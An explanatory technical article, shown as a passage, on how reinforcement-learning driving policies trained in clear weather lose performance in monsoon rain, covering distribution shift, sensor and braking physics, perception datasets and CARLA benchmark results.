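# How driving policies trained by reinforcement learning in clear weather perform in monsoon rain

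## What is being asked when a clear-weather policy is tested in the monsoon?

A driving policy is the learned function that turns a car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking, or into a planned path. One way to learn it is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Because early attempts go badly, researchers mostly train the program in a simulator, where the weather is sunny unless someone changes the setting. For example, ScenarioRunner, which scripts traffic scenes for the open-source driving simulator CARLA, sets the weather for a route to a sunny midday by default.

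A clear-weather policy is one trained only in dry, clear conditions. Monsoon conditions are sustained heavy or violent rain with low visibility, wet or flooded roads and altered traffic. The policy will probably drive worse in these conditions. How much worse depends on what the rain changes, when it arrives, and whether the car's mistakes affect what happens next in the test.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

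In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to keep its lane on 250 metres of private road. The experiment is old and small, so its parts are easy to see.

The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the car sits in the lane, how fast it moves, which way the road bends, how well the tyres hold. The *observation* is what the program actually receives, here one camera image plus the measured speed and steering angle. The *action* was a steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* at each moment was the car's forward speed, and an episode (one attempt at the road) ended when the safety driver took over. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

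$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9 in this experiment. Speed added up over time is distance, so a policy with a high return is roughly one that drives far before a human has to step in.

The car learned to drive without demonstrations. It travelled 7.35 metres between interventions when taking random actions and 22.7 metres when driving straight ahead at constant speed. After 35 training episodes, or 37 minutes, the learned policy travelled 143.2 metres between interventions. A version that first compressed each image into a short code drove the whole road without an intervention after only 11 episodes.

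Kendall and colleagues used a model-free method, in which the program learns from the results of its actions without first building a model of how the car and road behave. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed about 100 studies in CARLA for *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and found that more than 80% also used model-free methods. A model-free policy stores whatever it has learned about tyre grip in the same network weights as everything else, so there is no separate grip value that an engineer could lower for a wet road.

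The Twizy experiment also took a shortcut: it treated the observation as a good enough stand-in for the state. On an empty road at no more than 10 km/h that is fair. In traffic, a single image does not give the speed of an approaching car, a lorry can hide a cyclist, and no pixel directly measures friction. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Crisp-Drive*, therefore describe camera-only driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the physical state exists but the program never receives it. What the program can have is a belief, a probability distribution over possible states given all the images and actions so far:

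$$b_t=P(x_t\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the hidden physical state. Their system approximates this belief with a learned summary of the recent past. A clear-weather policy has learned to form such summaries from clear images only.

### Learning to drive by copying

Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, usually a human driver. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as a fit to $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the expert's action or path $y_i$:

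$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from the expert's. This distance is a rather blunt measure of driving, because two paths can be equally far from the expert's even if only one involves needless hard braking. Recordings of competent drivers also contain few recoveries from trouble, so a policy that drifts towards the kerb soon reaches situations for which it has no example. Reinforcement learning instead scores the consequences of actions, and the policy learns from its own mistakes during training, but this takes a great deal of practice.

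Imitating human recordings is still the dominant way to train driving policies that turn sensor data into a planned path (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026). Many current systems combine it with reinforcement learning. In the two-stage method that Yang and colleagues describe, imitation gives the policy basic competence, and a later stage, often reinforcement learning, refines it with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. The robotaxi operator Waymo also lists reinforcement learning among its training methods in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

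Rowe and colleagues reverse the order. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning on the simulator's exact positions of cars and lanes, which takes little compute because the teacher processes no images. A camera-based student then drives in the simulator, and the teacher supplies the correct path for each situation the student gets into. *DriveZero* (2026) similarly trains an action model by reinforcement and then distills it into a camera-only planner. In both designs, the camera-based student is the part that would face the rain, and it learned by copying a model trained by reinforcement. A result about "reinforcement learning in rain" can therefore concern either a policy trained directly by reinforcement or one that copied such a policy.

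### One step of driving as a product

In the reinforcement-learning literature "distribution shift" has meant several incompatible things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tidy this up by writing a single step of interaction as a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

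From left to right, the factors describe the car's state $s$, the observation $o$ from its sensors, its action $a$, the new state $s'$, and the reward $r$. The factor $p(s)$ represents an independent mechanism only at the start of a drive, because each later state results from the previous step. The factor $p(a\mid s,o)$ is the policy, though a camera-driven policy chooses actions from observations alone.

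A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that generated the training experience and the conditions at test time. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, at least one of the mechanisms behind the five factors has changed. Data can vary without a shift. For example, traffic is thin at noon and dense at six, but there is no shift if training covered the whole day and the mechanisms stayed the same. A change in the policy's weights through ordinary learning is not a distribution shift either.

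Two of the factors matter most for rain. Here $s$ is the road situation, excluding how the weather looks. Wibowo and colleagues include the weather's appearance in $s$ when they classify simulated weather.

An *observation shift* is a change in $p(o\mid s)$, so the same road situation $s$ produces different sensor readings $o$. If a lorry is 40 metres ahead with its brake lights on, the camera records a sharp outline in dry air but a red smear through a film of water on the lens. The distance and the correct action are the same in both cases.

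A *dynamics shift* is a change in $p(s'\mid s,a)$, meaning that the same action in the same situation has a different physical result. For example, if the policy commands the same braking at 50 km/h on a wet road as on a dry one, the car stops several metres farther on. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies a narrow version of this, in which the car's own response changes but its surroundings behave as before. In a monsoon, other drivers also slow down, bunch up or swerve around standing water. Since $s'$ includes their positions, these changes in their behaviour also change $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

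The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one shift may do nothing for the other. Rowe and colleagues move their student from simulated to real images by retraining its perception part and leaving its planning part alone. This suits a change of appearance, but it would not teach the planner to brake earlier. Test results can also differ between the two shifts. In one comparison that Wibowo and colleagues collect, a policy for a simulated running robot, trained by reinforcement learning without noise, lost 84% of its return when noise was added to its observations and 34% when noise of the same nominal size was added to its actions. They class the action noise as a dynamics shift. A single "robustness" score would have hidden this difference, though the figures do not rank the two shifts in general, because noise of equal size need not be equally severe.

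Simulators make it easy to change the weather and forget to change the road's grip. CARLA's ScenarioRunner, for example, has separate commands for the two, UpdateWeather and UpdateRoadFriction. A test that adds rain using only UpdateWeather makes the road look wet but leaves its friction at the dry value.

A car's sensors do not always reveal that something has changed. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, it still observes "left" 70% of the time. It can detect these two changes only by moving. Similarly, wet asphalt can look dry under street lamps, and the car may not detect the difference until it first brakes hard.

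### When the rain enters

A clear-weather policy tested in the monsoon meets rain that its training never contained. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a formalism that fits this case, the contextual Markov decision process. Each episode has a fixed context, such as the weather during a drive, and training and test episodes come from different sets of contexts. Here, the training contexts are all dry and the test contexts are monsoon conditions. The policy need not be told which context it is in. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, the context changes physical properties such as friction while the reward rule stays fixed, and the agent has only its observations to go on.

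Rain can also begin during the drive, in which case a fixed context no longer describes the conditions. Wibowo and colleagues treat a change during interaction as a separate regime, which can combine with a difference between training and test. A car trained in clear weather faces both when it meets a cloudburst partway through a drive, because the conditions are new to it and anything it has inferred about the road so far is out of date. CARLA can simulate such a drive by tying the weather to the percentage of the route completed.

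Finally, rain may have been present in training but rare. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) attributes a persistent clear-weather bias in driving datasets to the cost and danger of collecting bad-weather data. The size of the bias varies a lot between datasets. Rain accounts for only 0.5% of the laser-scanner frames in the Waymo Open Dataset, according to *SPG* (2021), a study of vehicle detection. In nuScenes, 165 of the 850 training and validation scenes are rainy, or 19%, by the count in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026). A policy trained on such data can behave like a clear-weather policy even though it has seen some rain. If 0.5% of training drives are wet and the policy scores half as well in the wet as in the dry, its average training score is only 0.25% lower than if it drove equally well in both, so the training signal for improving in rain is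 weak.

### A frozen policy on a live road

A *zero-shot test* measures how a policy performs in new conditions without further training or adaptation. The line between zero-shot testing and adaptation is a little less clear for policies with memory. The zero-shot survey allows a policy to use the whole history of the current drive, so a car could skid slightly at the first junction and brake earlier at the second without any change to its weights. Wibowo and colleagues, however, count learning from experience after the conditions change as adaptation, even when the weights stay fixed. It therefore helps to know whether the score for a policy with memory covers the first minute of rain or the tenth.

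In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions determine what it senses next. An open-loop test instead replays a recording and compares the policy's output with what the original driver did. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. Suppose rain makes the policy detect a lorry ahead half a second late. In the replay, the policy produces a few poor outputs, and the recording then continues from where the human driver safely stopped. In a closed loop, the car is now closer to the lorry and has less room to brake, a situation its training may never have contained. Yang and colleagues give the accumulation of such small errors as a main reason why training a policy to imitate recordings falls short, and an open-loop score cannot measure that accumulation.

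### The question as a formula

Take one policy $\pi$ with frozen weights and let $w$ stand for the weather, clear or monsoon. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* writes the probability of a whole drive as a product over its steps. With the sensors added, and for a policy without memory, the product is

$$p_w(\text{drive})=p_w(s_0)\prod_{t}p_w(o_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,p_w(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

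Only $\pi$ lacks the subscript $w$. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive passes through the changed factors 6,000 times. The policy's expected return in weather $w$ is the average over all such drives,

$$J_w(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

and the question is how $J_{\text{monsoon}}(\pi)$ compares with $J_{\text{clear}}(\pi)$ when the reward rule is the same in both. The zero-shot survey calls the plain difference between training and test returns the generalisation gap. *Relative degradation* expresses it as a share of the training-condition score:

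$$\frac{J_{\text{clear}}(\pi)-J_{\text{monsoon}}(\pi)}{J_{\text{clear}}(\pi)}\times 100\%$$

Neither number can be interpreted without the raw scores. A policy that acts at random may have a gap of zero because it performs equally badly everywhere. Wibowo and colleagues' figures for simulated robot-hand tasks with altered colours show a milder case. A method called SRM lost 12% of its success rate and one called SGQN lost 30%, yet SGQN still succeeded slightly more often, at 62% against 59%.

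A large gap can also mislead, because the monsoon is harder for any driver. The Twizy's reward was forward speed, so a car that prudently halved its speed for a drive of fixed duration would earn half the return without making a mistake. A second policy, trained in the rain and run on the same routes, gives an idea of what the conditions allow. If the clear-weather policy scores lower than this second policy, better training might recover the difference.

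## What does monsoon rain change about driving?

Monsoon rain changes what the sensors record, how well the tyres grip and what is on the road. All three depend on how hard it rains, which the word "heavy" describes only loosely.

### How hard it rains

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) classifies rain by its average rate over three minutes. Its guide *Observation of Present and Past Weather; State of the Ground* defines rain as slight, or light, below 2.5 millimetres an hour (mm/h), moderate up to 10, heavy up to 50 and violent above that. The US Air Force manual *AFMAN 15-111* (2019) sets the threshold for heavy rain at 0.30 inches, or 7.6 mm, an hour. The Malaysian state of Sarawak, on its gauge website iHydro Sarawak (2026), reserves "heavy" for more than 30 mm in an hour, so rain at 20 mm/h is moderate there but heavy under the WMO definition.

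Some of the best measurements from a driver's seat come from Singapore. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *ERF*, drove towards storms there between July and December 2023 and filmed more than 30 videos. Four showed violent rain, measured at 56.8 to 76.0 mm/h at the nearest weather station. The *SMART-Rain Dataset*, also from Singapore, has 31.8 hours of driving in rain, but only 3.6 of those hours were in heavy rain. Rain can be much heavier than this. During the storm of 20 July 2021 in Zhengzhou, China, more than 200 mm fell in one hour.

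The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives little weight to laboratory results at 95 mm/h because it considers rainfall above 50 mm/h rare even in the tropics. But Yang, Zhang and Wang argue that nearly three billion people live where violent rain is common. Both can be true, since a fleet that drives all year will often encounter rain that is rare per hour of driving.

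Hourly totals can also understate how hard the rain falls within the hour. On 22 November 2026, one Kuching gauge registered almost nothing for sixteen hours, then 17 mm in an hour, then two dry hours, then 14.5 mm. If those 17 mm fell within ten minutes, the rate was 102 mm/h, which is violent under WMO's three-minute rule. iHydro Sarawak describes monsoon rain as long, with intermittent heavy bursts. The bursts seem to be getting worse in India. *Disrupted monsoons force India to face climate threat* (Krishnan, 2026) cites climate scientists who say that average seasonal rainfall shows no systematic trend, but that short periods of extreme rain and long dry spells are both increasing.

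### What the sensors lose

Water in the air or on the glass causes an observation shift, which takes a different form in each kind of sensor.

Rain degrades camera images in different ways as it gets heavier. In light rain, Yang, Zhang and Wang found little more than a wet road and a few drops on the windscreen. In heavy rain, the drops on the glass are large and dense but keep clear edges, and the streaks in the air form a fog-like veil that lowers the contrast of distant buildings. The wipers smear the drops into a thin film that blurs the view. In violent rain, the drops merge into sheets of running water with no clear edges. The sheets are uneven in thickness, so they bend light differently across the glass. The veil now lowers the contrast of nearby objects too, and new drops land almost as soon as the wiper has passed. At night, wet asphalt adds glare by reflecting headlamps and traffic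 lights in long streaks.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested camera, lidar and radar side by side in an indoor rain hall in Germany while a white Audi drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away. They used rain rates of 16 and 98 mm/h, and called the lower rate light, though the WMO would class it as heavy. Rain blurred the images, but by day it lowered an object detector's confidence score for the car much less than dense fog did. This is mildly encouraging for cameras, but 20 metres is a short distance, and rain obscures more at longer range. In the dark, with only the car's own lights on, the detector often missed the car altogether.

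Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Rain removes some real reflections and adds false ones. In the same hall, the number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in the dry to about 8,000 in rain, partly because puddles deflected the beams away from the sensor. Drops close to the lidar also produced false points. Sezgin and colleagues used an Ouster lidar, and rain in the air and on the ground degraded its signal, although an Ouster executive told Grant (2022), in *Seeing in the rain*, that water does not obscure a lidar's signal, even with droplets on the sensor.

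Radar degrades least in rain. It returned many points from the approaching Audi in every condition, though the fewest in heavy rain, perhaps because a film of water formed on its cover. It also detected raindrops, out to about 5 metres at the lower rainfall rate and 11 metres at the higher one. Radar cannot distinguish lane markings, because they lie flat on the road, so a car whose camera fails in a storm may still detect the lorry ahead but lose track of its own lane.

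### Grip and braking distance

Water between tyre and road causes a dynamics shift by reducing friction. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is the largest braking force the tyres can produce, divided by the weight of the car. Braking has to remove the car's kinetic energy, so at full braking from speed $v$ over a distance $d$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2=\mu mg\,d\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

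where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The mass $m$ cancels. The table uses round, illustrative values of $\mu$ for a car at 50 km/h. Real values depend on the tread, the surface, the speed and the depth of the water.

| Road | $\mu$ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Speed at which the car stops within 14 m | Impact speed if braking from 50 km/h starts 14 m from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 14 m | 50 km/h | 0 |
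| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 25 m | 38 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Near aquaplaning | 0.1 | 98 m | 19 km/h | 46 km/h |

Track tests by the American motoring association AAA, reported in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), provide a partial check on the dry value. On dry asphalt, a Toyota RAV4 braked automatically from 56 km/h to a stop in about 23 metres. Its average deceleration was therefore 0.54 $g$, so $\mu$ was at least 0.54.

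The last column of the table matters most for a clear-weather policy. A policy that has learned to brake from 50 km/h as late as a dry road allows will hit the obstacle at 33 km/h on a wet one, even if it perceives everything correctly. To stop in the same distance, it would have to start braking at 38 km/h, because the safe speed is proportional to the square root of friction: $50\times\sqrt{0.4/0.7}\approx 38$. The same rule applies to bends. A car can take a bend of radius $r$ at no more than $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, so for a 50-metre radius the limit drops from about 67 to 50 km/h.

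The formula covers only the distance travelled after the brakes engage. If spray on the windscreen delays detection by half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before it starts braking. With that delay, a car has to be driving at about 31 km/h to stop within 14 metres at $\mu=0.4$. The observation shift (later detection) and the dynamics shift (lower friction) both add to the total stopping distance.

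In the extreme case, the car aquaplanes because its tyres cannot push the water aside fast enough and ride up onto it. Braking and steering then have little effect. Aquaplaning depends strongly on speed, so a policy that slows down early may avoid it entirely.

### Standing water and other traffic

Flooding changes the scene, while drops on a lens only give the policy a worse image of the same road. When half a metre of water covers the road, the correct action also changes, and may be to stop or turn round. Floods are more likely after long dry spells because hard, dry ground absorbs less of the next downpour.

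Standing water changes both what a camera records and how the car handles. It hides lane markings, kerbs and potholes, and it reflects the sky. It also drags on the wheels or lifts them off the road. Motor Authority, a car news site, describes detecting standing water as a challenge and judging its depth as a harder one. A thin film of water and a deep, flooded hole can look much the same from above.

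Having more cars, or different ones, at the start of a drive is a change in the scene, while changes in how other drivers behave belong to the dynamics shift. Some of what appears on the road is unfamiliar. A photograph in Krishnan's report shows a man clinging to the side of a motorised rickshaw as it drives through a flooded New Delhi street. Measurements of changes in the scene are hard to find. Yang, Zhang and Wang, for instance, cut redundant clips of traffic jams and red lights from their recordings, which suits a study of image quality but removes some of the traffic that a policy would have to handle.

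### What perception models make of real monsoon streets

Two datasets test how well image models cope with such streets. Neither tests a driving policy. The models perform semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class such as road, car or person, and they learned it from labelled images. The usual score for a class $c$ is intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU}_c=\frac{|\text{true}_c\cap\text{predicted}_c|}{|\text{true}_c\cup\text{predicted}_c|}$$

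and mIoU is its mean over all classes, as a percentage.

Yang, Zhang and Wang kept 14,757 unlabelled frames from their four violent storms and labelled another 100 by hand in 18 classes. They tested models that had learned this labelling task from Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images taken in good weather. Four large pre-trained image models scored between 52.0 and 59.8. Methods designed to carry over to unseen conditions scored between 47.6 and 62.4, the best result in the study. Models that also trained on unlabelled frames of violent rain did no better, scoring between 41.2 and 50.0, but they were built on older and smaller networks.

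The averages hide large differences between classes. The best model scored 93 on road and 90 on cars, but 48 on people, 25 on bicycles and 18 on riders. Rain is not the only cause of the low scores, because small classes are difficult in any weather and 100 frames cannot contain many cyclists. But a car must not miss these road users. Some individual errors are also more serious than the averages suggest. In one frame, running water on the glass covered a car, and three models labelled it as fence, wall and road. The road label is the most dangerous, because a planner would brake for a wall but might not brake for road.

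No model in the study has a clear-weather score on the same streets, so the relative degradation is unknown. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, in *IDD-AW*, come closer to one. They recorded 5,000 labelled images in India, each as a pair of one colour and one near-infrared picture: 1,500 in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in low light and 1,000 in snow. The labels match those of an earlier Indian dataset, IDD, which contains clear daylight scenes. The same network, trained on different data, gave these scores:

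| Training data | mIoU on its own test set | mIoU in IDD-AW rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (good weather) | 83 | 46 |
| ACDC (rain, fog, night and snow) | 75 | 47 |
| IDD (clear weather, India) | 73 | 52 |
| IDD-AW (bad weather, India) | 64 | 62 |

The model trained on IDD's clear images of Indian roads lost 21 points in the rain, or 29% of its score. Training on IDD-AW recovered 10 of those points, which suggests about half the loss came from the training data and the rest from harder images. This split is rough because the two test sets show different streets and IDD has twice as many training images as IDD-AW.

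The second row is more surprising because training on ACDC, which includes 1,000 rainy images, helped hardly more than training on Cityscapes and less than training on clear-weather images from India. Differences in labels and dataset size make the comparison less reliable. Even so, training on rain elsewhere apparently prepares a model for an Indian monsoon no better than training in clear weather on Indian traffic, which includes rickshaws.

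Shaik and colleagues also object to mIoU itself, since it counts a car mistaken for a bus as no better than a car mistaken for road. Their "Safe mIoU" arranges the classes in a tree and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the true and the predicted class:

$$I^{\text{safe}}_c=I_{c,c}-\sum_{s\neq c}\frac{d(c,s)}{n}\,I_{c,s}$$

Here $I_{c,c}$ is the ordinary IoU, and $I_{c,s}$ is the overlap between true class $c$ and predicted class $s$ divided by the same union (all pixels that are truly $c$ or predicted as $c$). $d$ is the distance in the tree, and $n$ is the number of levels, here four. This form applies to classes that matter for safety, such as vehicles, people and roadside objects. For people in the rain, the score of the network trained on IDD-AW, which includes rain, falls from 48 to 15. The network therefore assigned many of the pedestrian pixels it missed to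 quite unrelated classes.

The dataset doesn't include rainfall rates, and the team shortlisted "visually appealing" frames, which probably excluded the moments when nothing was visible. Its rain scores are therefore best read as results for wet Indian streets in general. Only the Singapore set covers violent rain.

### Artificial rain on test tracks

AAA tested the observation shift almost in isolation. Its engineers mounted a nozzle on each of four 2020 crossovers and sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen with the wipers running. The asphalt stayed dry, and the radar was not sprayed. The cars ran commercial driver-assistance systems, so the results apply to cameras behind wet glass and are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

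At 72 km/h, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 sprayed runs. A Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs, while a Hyundai Santa Fe drifted left and then recovered. Even in dry conditions, the RAV4 left the road in one of its four runs.

The emergency-braking results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. At 56 km/h, wetting the windscreen raised the share of runs that ended in a collision with a dummy car from 17% to 33%, or from two runs in twelve to four, across three cars. The RAV4 accounted for the whole increase, going from no collisions to three. The Buick Enclave hit the dummy once with a wet windscreen and twice with a dry one, and the Santa Fe never hit it. At 40 km/h the RAV4 hit the dummy in both sprayed runs, and the testers then stopped to avoid damaging the car. In one of these runs it gave its warning at the usual distance but began braking at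 7 metres instead of about 18, so the camera may have detected the dummy and then lost it. Grant reports that none of the cars warned the driver that the water had impaired the system.

A wet road would have made the results worse. In its dry runs at 56 km/h, the RAV4 started braking about 23 metres from the dummy and stopped 20 centimetres short of it. If it braked at the same point on a wet road with a friction coefficient of $\mu=0.4$, it would hit the dummy at about 28 km/h, even with a clean windscreen.

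Singapore's test centre for autonomous vehicles, CETRAN, reproduces more monsoon conditions. A government description (Smart Nation Singapore, 2017) lists a rain simulator with variable intensity and a partly submerged stretch of road, where a vehicle has to respond to a flood and find its way out. In *Opening Address by Minister Khaw Boon Wan*, the transport minister presented the rain simulator as a way to develop vehicles for low visibility. The simulator's overhead frame can deliver nine inches of rain an hour (about 229 mm/h), according to Motor Authority. This is three times the rate in the wettest of the Singapore videos and a little above that of the Zhengzhou storm. These sources describe the equipment but give no driving scores.

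The rain a machine produces can differ from its setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite calibrations of two European facilities. At an outdoor rig in Germany, a setting of 50 mm/h, the threshold for violent rain, produced an average of 31 mm/h, which is heavy rain. At a French facility, a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h. In their own experiment, two paths through the same 2.4 by 7.2 metre patch of artificial rain were equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h, which the WMO classes as heavy and moderate respectively.

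Drop size also affects lidar returns. In one reviewed experiment, returns from a target fell as the rain rate rose, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles and so the drop size. In the *LIBRE* (2020) tests, lidars under the sprinklers of a Japanese weather chamber detected upright "rain pillars", solid-looking columns of water that natural rain does not produce.

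## How much do reinforcement-learning policies lose when the weather changes?

When the weather changes, reinforcement-learning policies lose anywhere from none to all of their score, depending on the study, the method and the time of day. Almost all of these scores come from the CARLA simulator, where a researcher can switch from a clear noon to a rainy sunset with one command. Most of the policies are small networks that steer from a single camera, and they drive in closed loop with frozen weights.

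### Policies that had already trained in rain

The oldest results come from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator. It compared three drivers: a pipeline of separate modules for perception, planning and control; a network that imitated 14 hours of human driving; and a network that learned by reinforcement over about 12 days of simulated driving.

Training took place in one town and four weathers: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain. The new weathers in the test were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. The car had to reach a goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h, and collisions did not end the attempt. Each driver made 25 attempts for every combination of task, town and set of weathers. The reinforcement-learning driver reached the goal in these percentages of attempts:

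| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, empty street | 89 | 86 | 74 |
| One turn, empty streets | 34 | 16 | 12 |
| Any destination, empty streets | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Any destination, with traffic | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that new weather is easier to handle than a new town. This is clearly true of the imitation driver, whose score on the third task fell from 86% to 84% in new weather but to 40% in the new town. The modular pipeline even improved in new weather, from 80% to 94%, because its perception network happened to work better there. For the reinforcement-learning driver, the conclusion holds only on the two easier tasks. On the third, its score fell from 14% to 2% in new weather (a loss of 86%) and to 3% in the new town (a loss of 79%). The 14% starting score left little room for a further fall, and 25 attempts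 are far too few to distinguish 2% from 3%.

New weather made some errors more frequent and others less frequent. In traffic, the reinforcement-learning policy strayed into the opposite lane every 90 metres in new weather, compared with every 180 metres in training conditions. It hit fixed objects every 240 metres instead of every 420. But it drove farther between collisions with other cars, 850 metres instead of 580.

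All three drivers had trained in rain, so none was a clear-weather policy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the small losses of the two stronger drivers to the variety of weather in training.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, kept the same four training weathers but began reinforcement learning from a network that had already imitated human drivers. The result was a much better driver, which reached 93% of its destinations on empty streets in training conditions. They also reported its success rate for single weathers that training had not included:

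| Weather | Training town (%) | New town (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92 | 95 |
| Medium rain at noon | 96 | 52 |
| Cloudy sunset | 96 | 85 |
| Wet road, cloudy sunset | 64 | 90 |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56 | 5 |

In the training town, medium rain at noon did not lower the driver's score, while hard rain at sunset reduced it by 40%. Liang and colleagues report a mean success rate of 87% over four of these weathers (all but the wet, cloudy sunset), but this average makes the loss in hard rain look mild. In the new town, the driver reached 53% of its destinations in the familiar weathers and only 5% in hard rain at sunset, so unfamiliar streets and heavy rain together were far worse than either alone. Liang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor visibility of the road and its surroundings.

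Training had included daytime rain and a clear sunset, but no rain at sunset, so the driver failed on a new combination of familiar conditions. The results for the wet, cloudy sunset are harder to explain, because the driver did much better in the new town (90%) than in the training town (64%). Differences between routes probably account for some of that gap, so any single cell is weak evidence on its own.

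### One training setting, three levels of difficulty

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closer to answering the question in *RL-ViGen* by training in a single fixed setting. They trained seven methods on a CARLA highway for a million frames each, with five random seeds per method, and then tested the policies in unseen conditions without further training. The paper describes the training weather only as a default.

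The tests have three levels, each with two weather presets. The easy level has the two mildest presets, one bright and one dim. The medium level has soft rain and hard rain at sunset, and the hard level has two harsh presets in low light. Rainfall, road wetness and lighting all vary between levels, so a drop in performance from one level to the next can't be attributed to any one of them.

The original paper gives returns for the tests but only learning curves for training. In a 2026 reanalysis, Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training returns from those curves by averaging over the last tenth of training. The training column and the relative degradation (the percentages in brackets) are therefore approximate.

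| Method | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 90 (3%) | 63 (32%) | 45 (51%) |
| SVEA | 90 | 98 (8% gain) | 65 (28%) | 22 (76%) |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 (37%) | 58 (36%) | 22 (76%) |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 38 (58%) | 8.7 (90%) | 3.2 (96%) |
| CURL | 87 | 34 (61%) | 4.7 (95%) | 1.1 (99%) |
| SGQN | 49 | 36 (27%) | 30 (39%) | 6.4 (87%) |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 (17%) | 22 (43%) | 23 (40%) |

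Four methods had training returns of about 90, so it was impossible to tell from those returns which would perform well in rain. On the medium level, SVEA and SRM, which train on strongly altered copies of the camera images, kept about 70% of their return. DrQ-v2, which only shifts its images by a few pixels, kept 10%. SVEA's gain on the easy level is small enough to be an error from reading values off a graph.

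DrQ lost the smallest share of its reward on the hard level, 40%, but it drove poorly even in clear weather, and SRM still earned about twice as much on the hard level. Yuan, Yang and colleagues suspect that DrQ had learned to produce much the same actions whatever image it received. Changing the weather would have little effect on a policy that largely ignores its camera, but such a policy would also drive badly in clear weather.

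The benchmark also moved the policies from the highway to narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts, where no method had a return above 16. The main text of the paper places these drives in hard rain at sunset, but its appendix gives their weather as the same as in training. If the main text is right, the policies faced new roads and new weather at once, so their low returns don't confirm the 2017 study's finding that new roads are harder than new weather.

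### Is it the rain or the light?

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of a clear-weather policy in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with four methods on a CARLA highway at clear noon and tested them in five other weathers, with three training runs per method and ten drives per weather. The score is the average distance in metres that the car covered without a collision in at most 1,000 time steps. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no special preparation for altered images. SCPL, the paper's own method, trains the policy to act similarly on original and altered images.

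| Weather | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 ± 110 | 297 ± 14 | 614 ± 41 | 643 ± 87 |
| Wet road, noon | 468 ± 68 | 353 ± 112 | 473 ± 187 | 564 ± 123 |
| Hard rain, noon | 306 ± 114 | 268 ± 89 | 406 ± 63 | 442 ± 199 |
| Wet road, sunset | 23 ± 16 | 125 ± 36 | 39 ± 17 | 271 ± 28 |
| Soft rain, sunset | 45 ± 25 | 22 ± 5 | 59 ± 44 | 243 ± 29 |
| Medium rain, sunset | 44 ± 24 | 42 ± 31 | 63 ± 46 | 242 ± 11 |

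Heavier rain was not the main difficulty for plain SAC. It drove 306 metres in hard rain at noon, a loss of 35%, but only 45 metres in soft rain at sunset, a loss of 90%. Its worst result came at sunset on a wet road with no rain falling.

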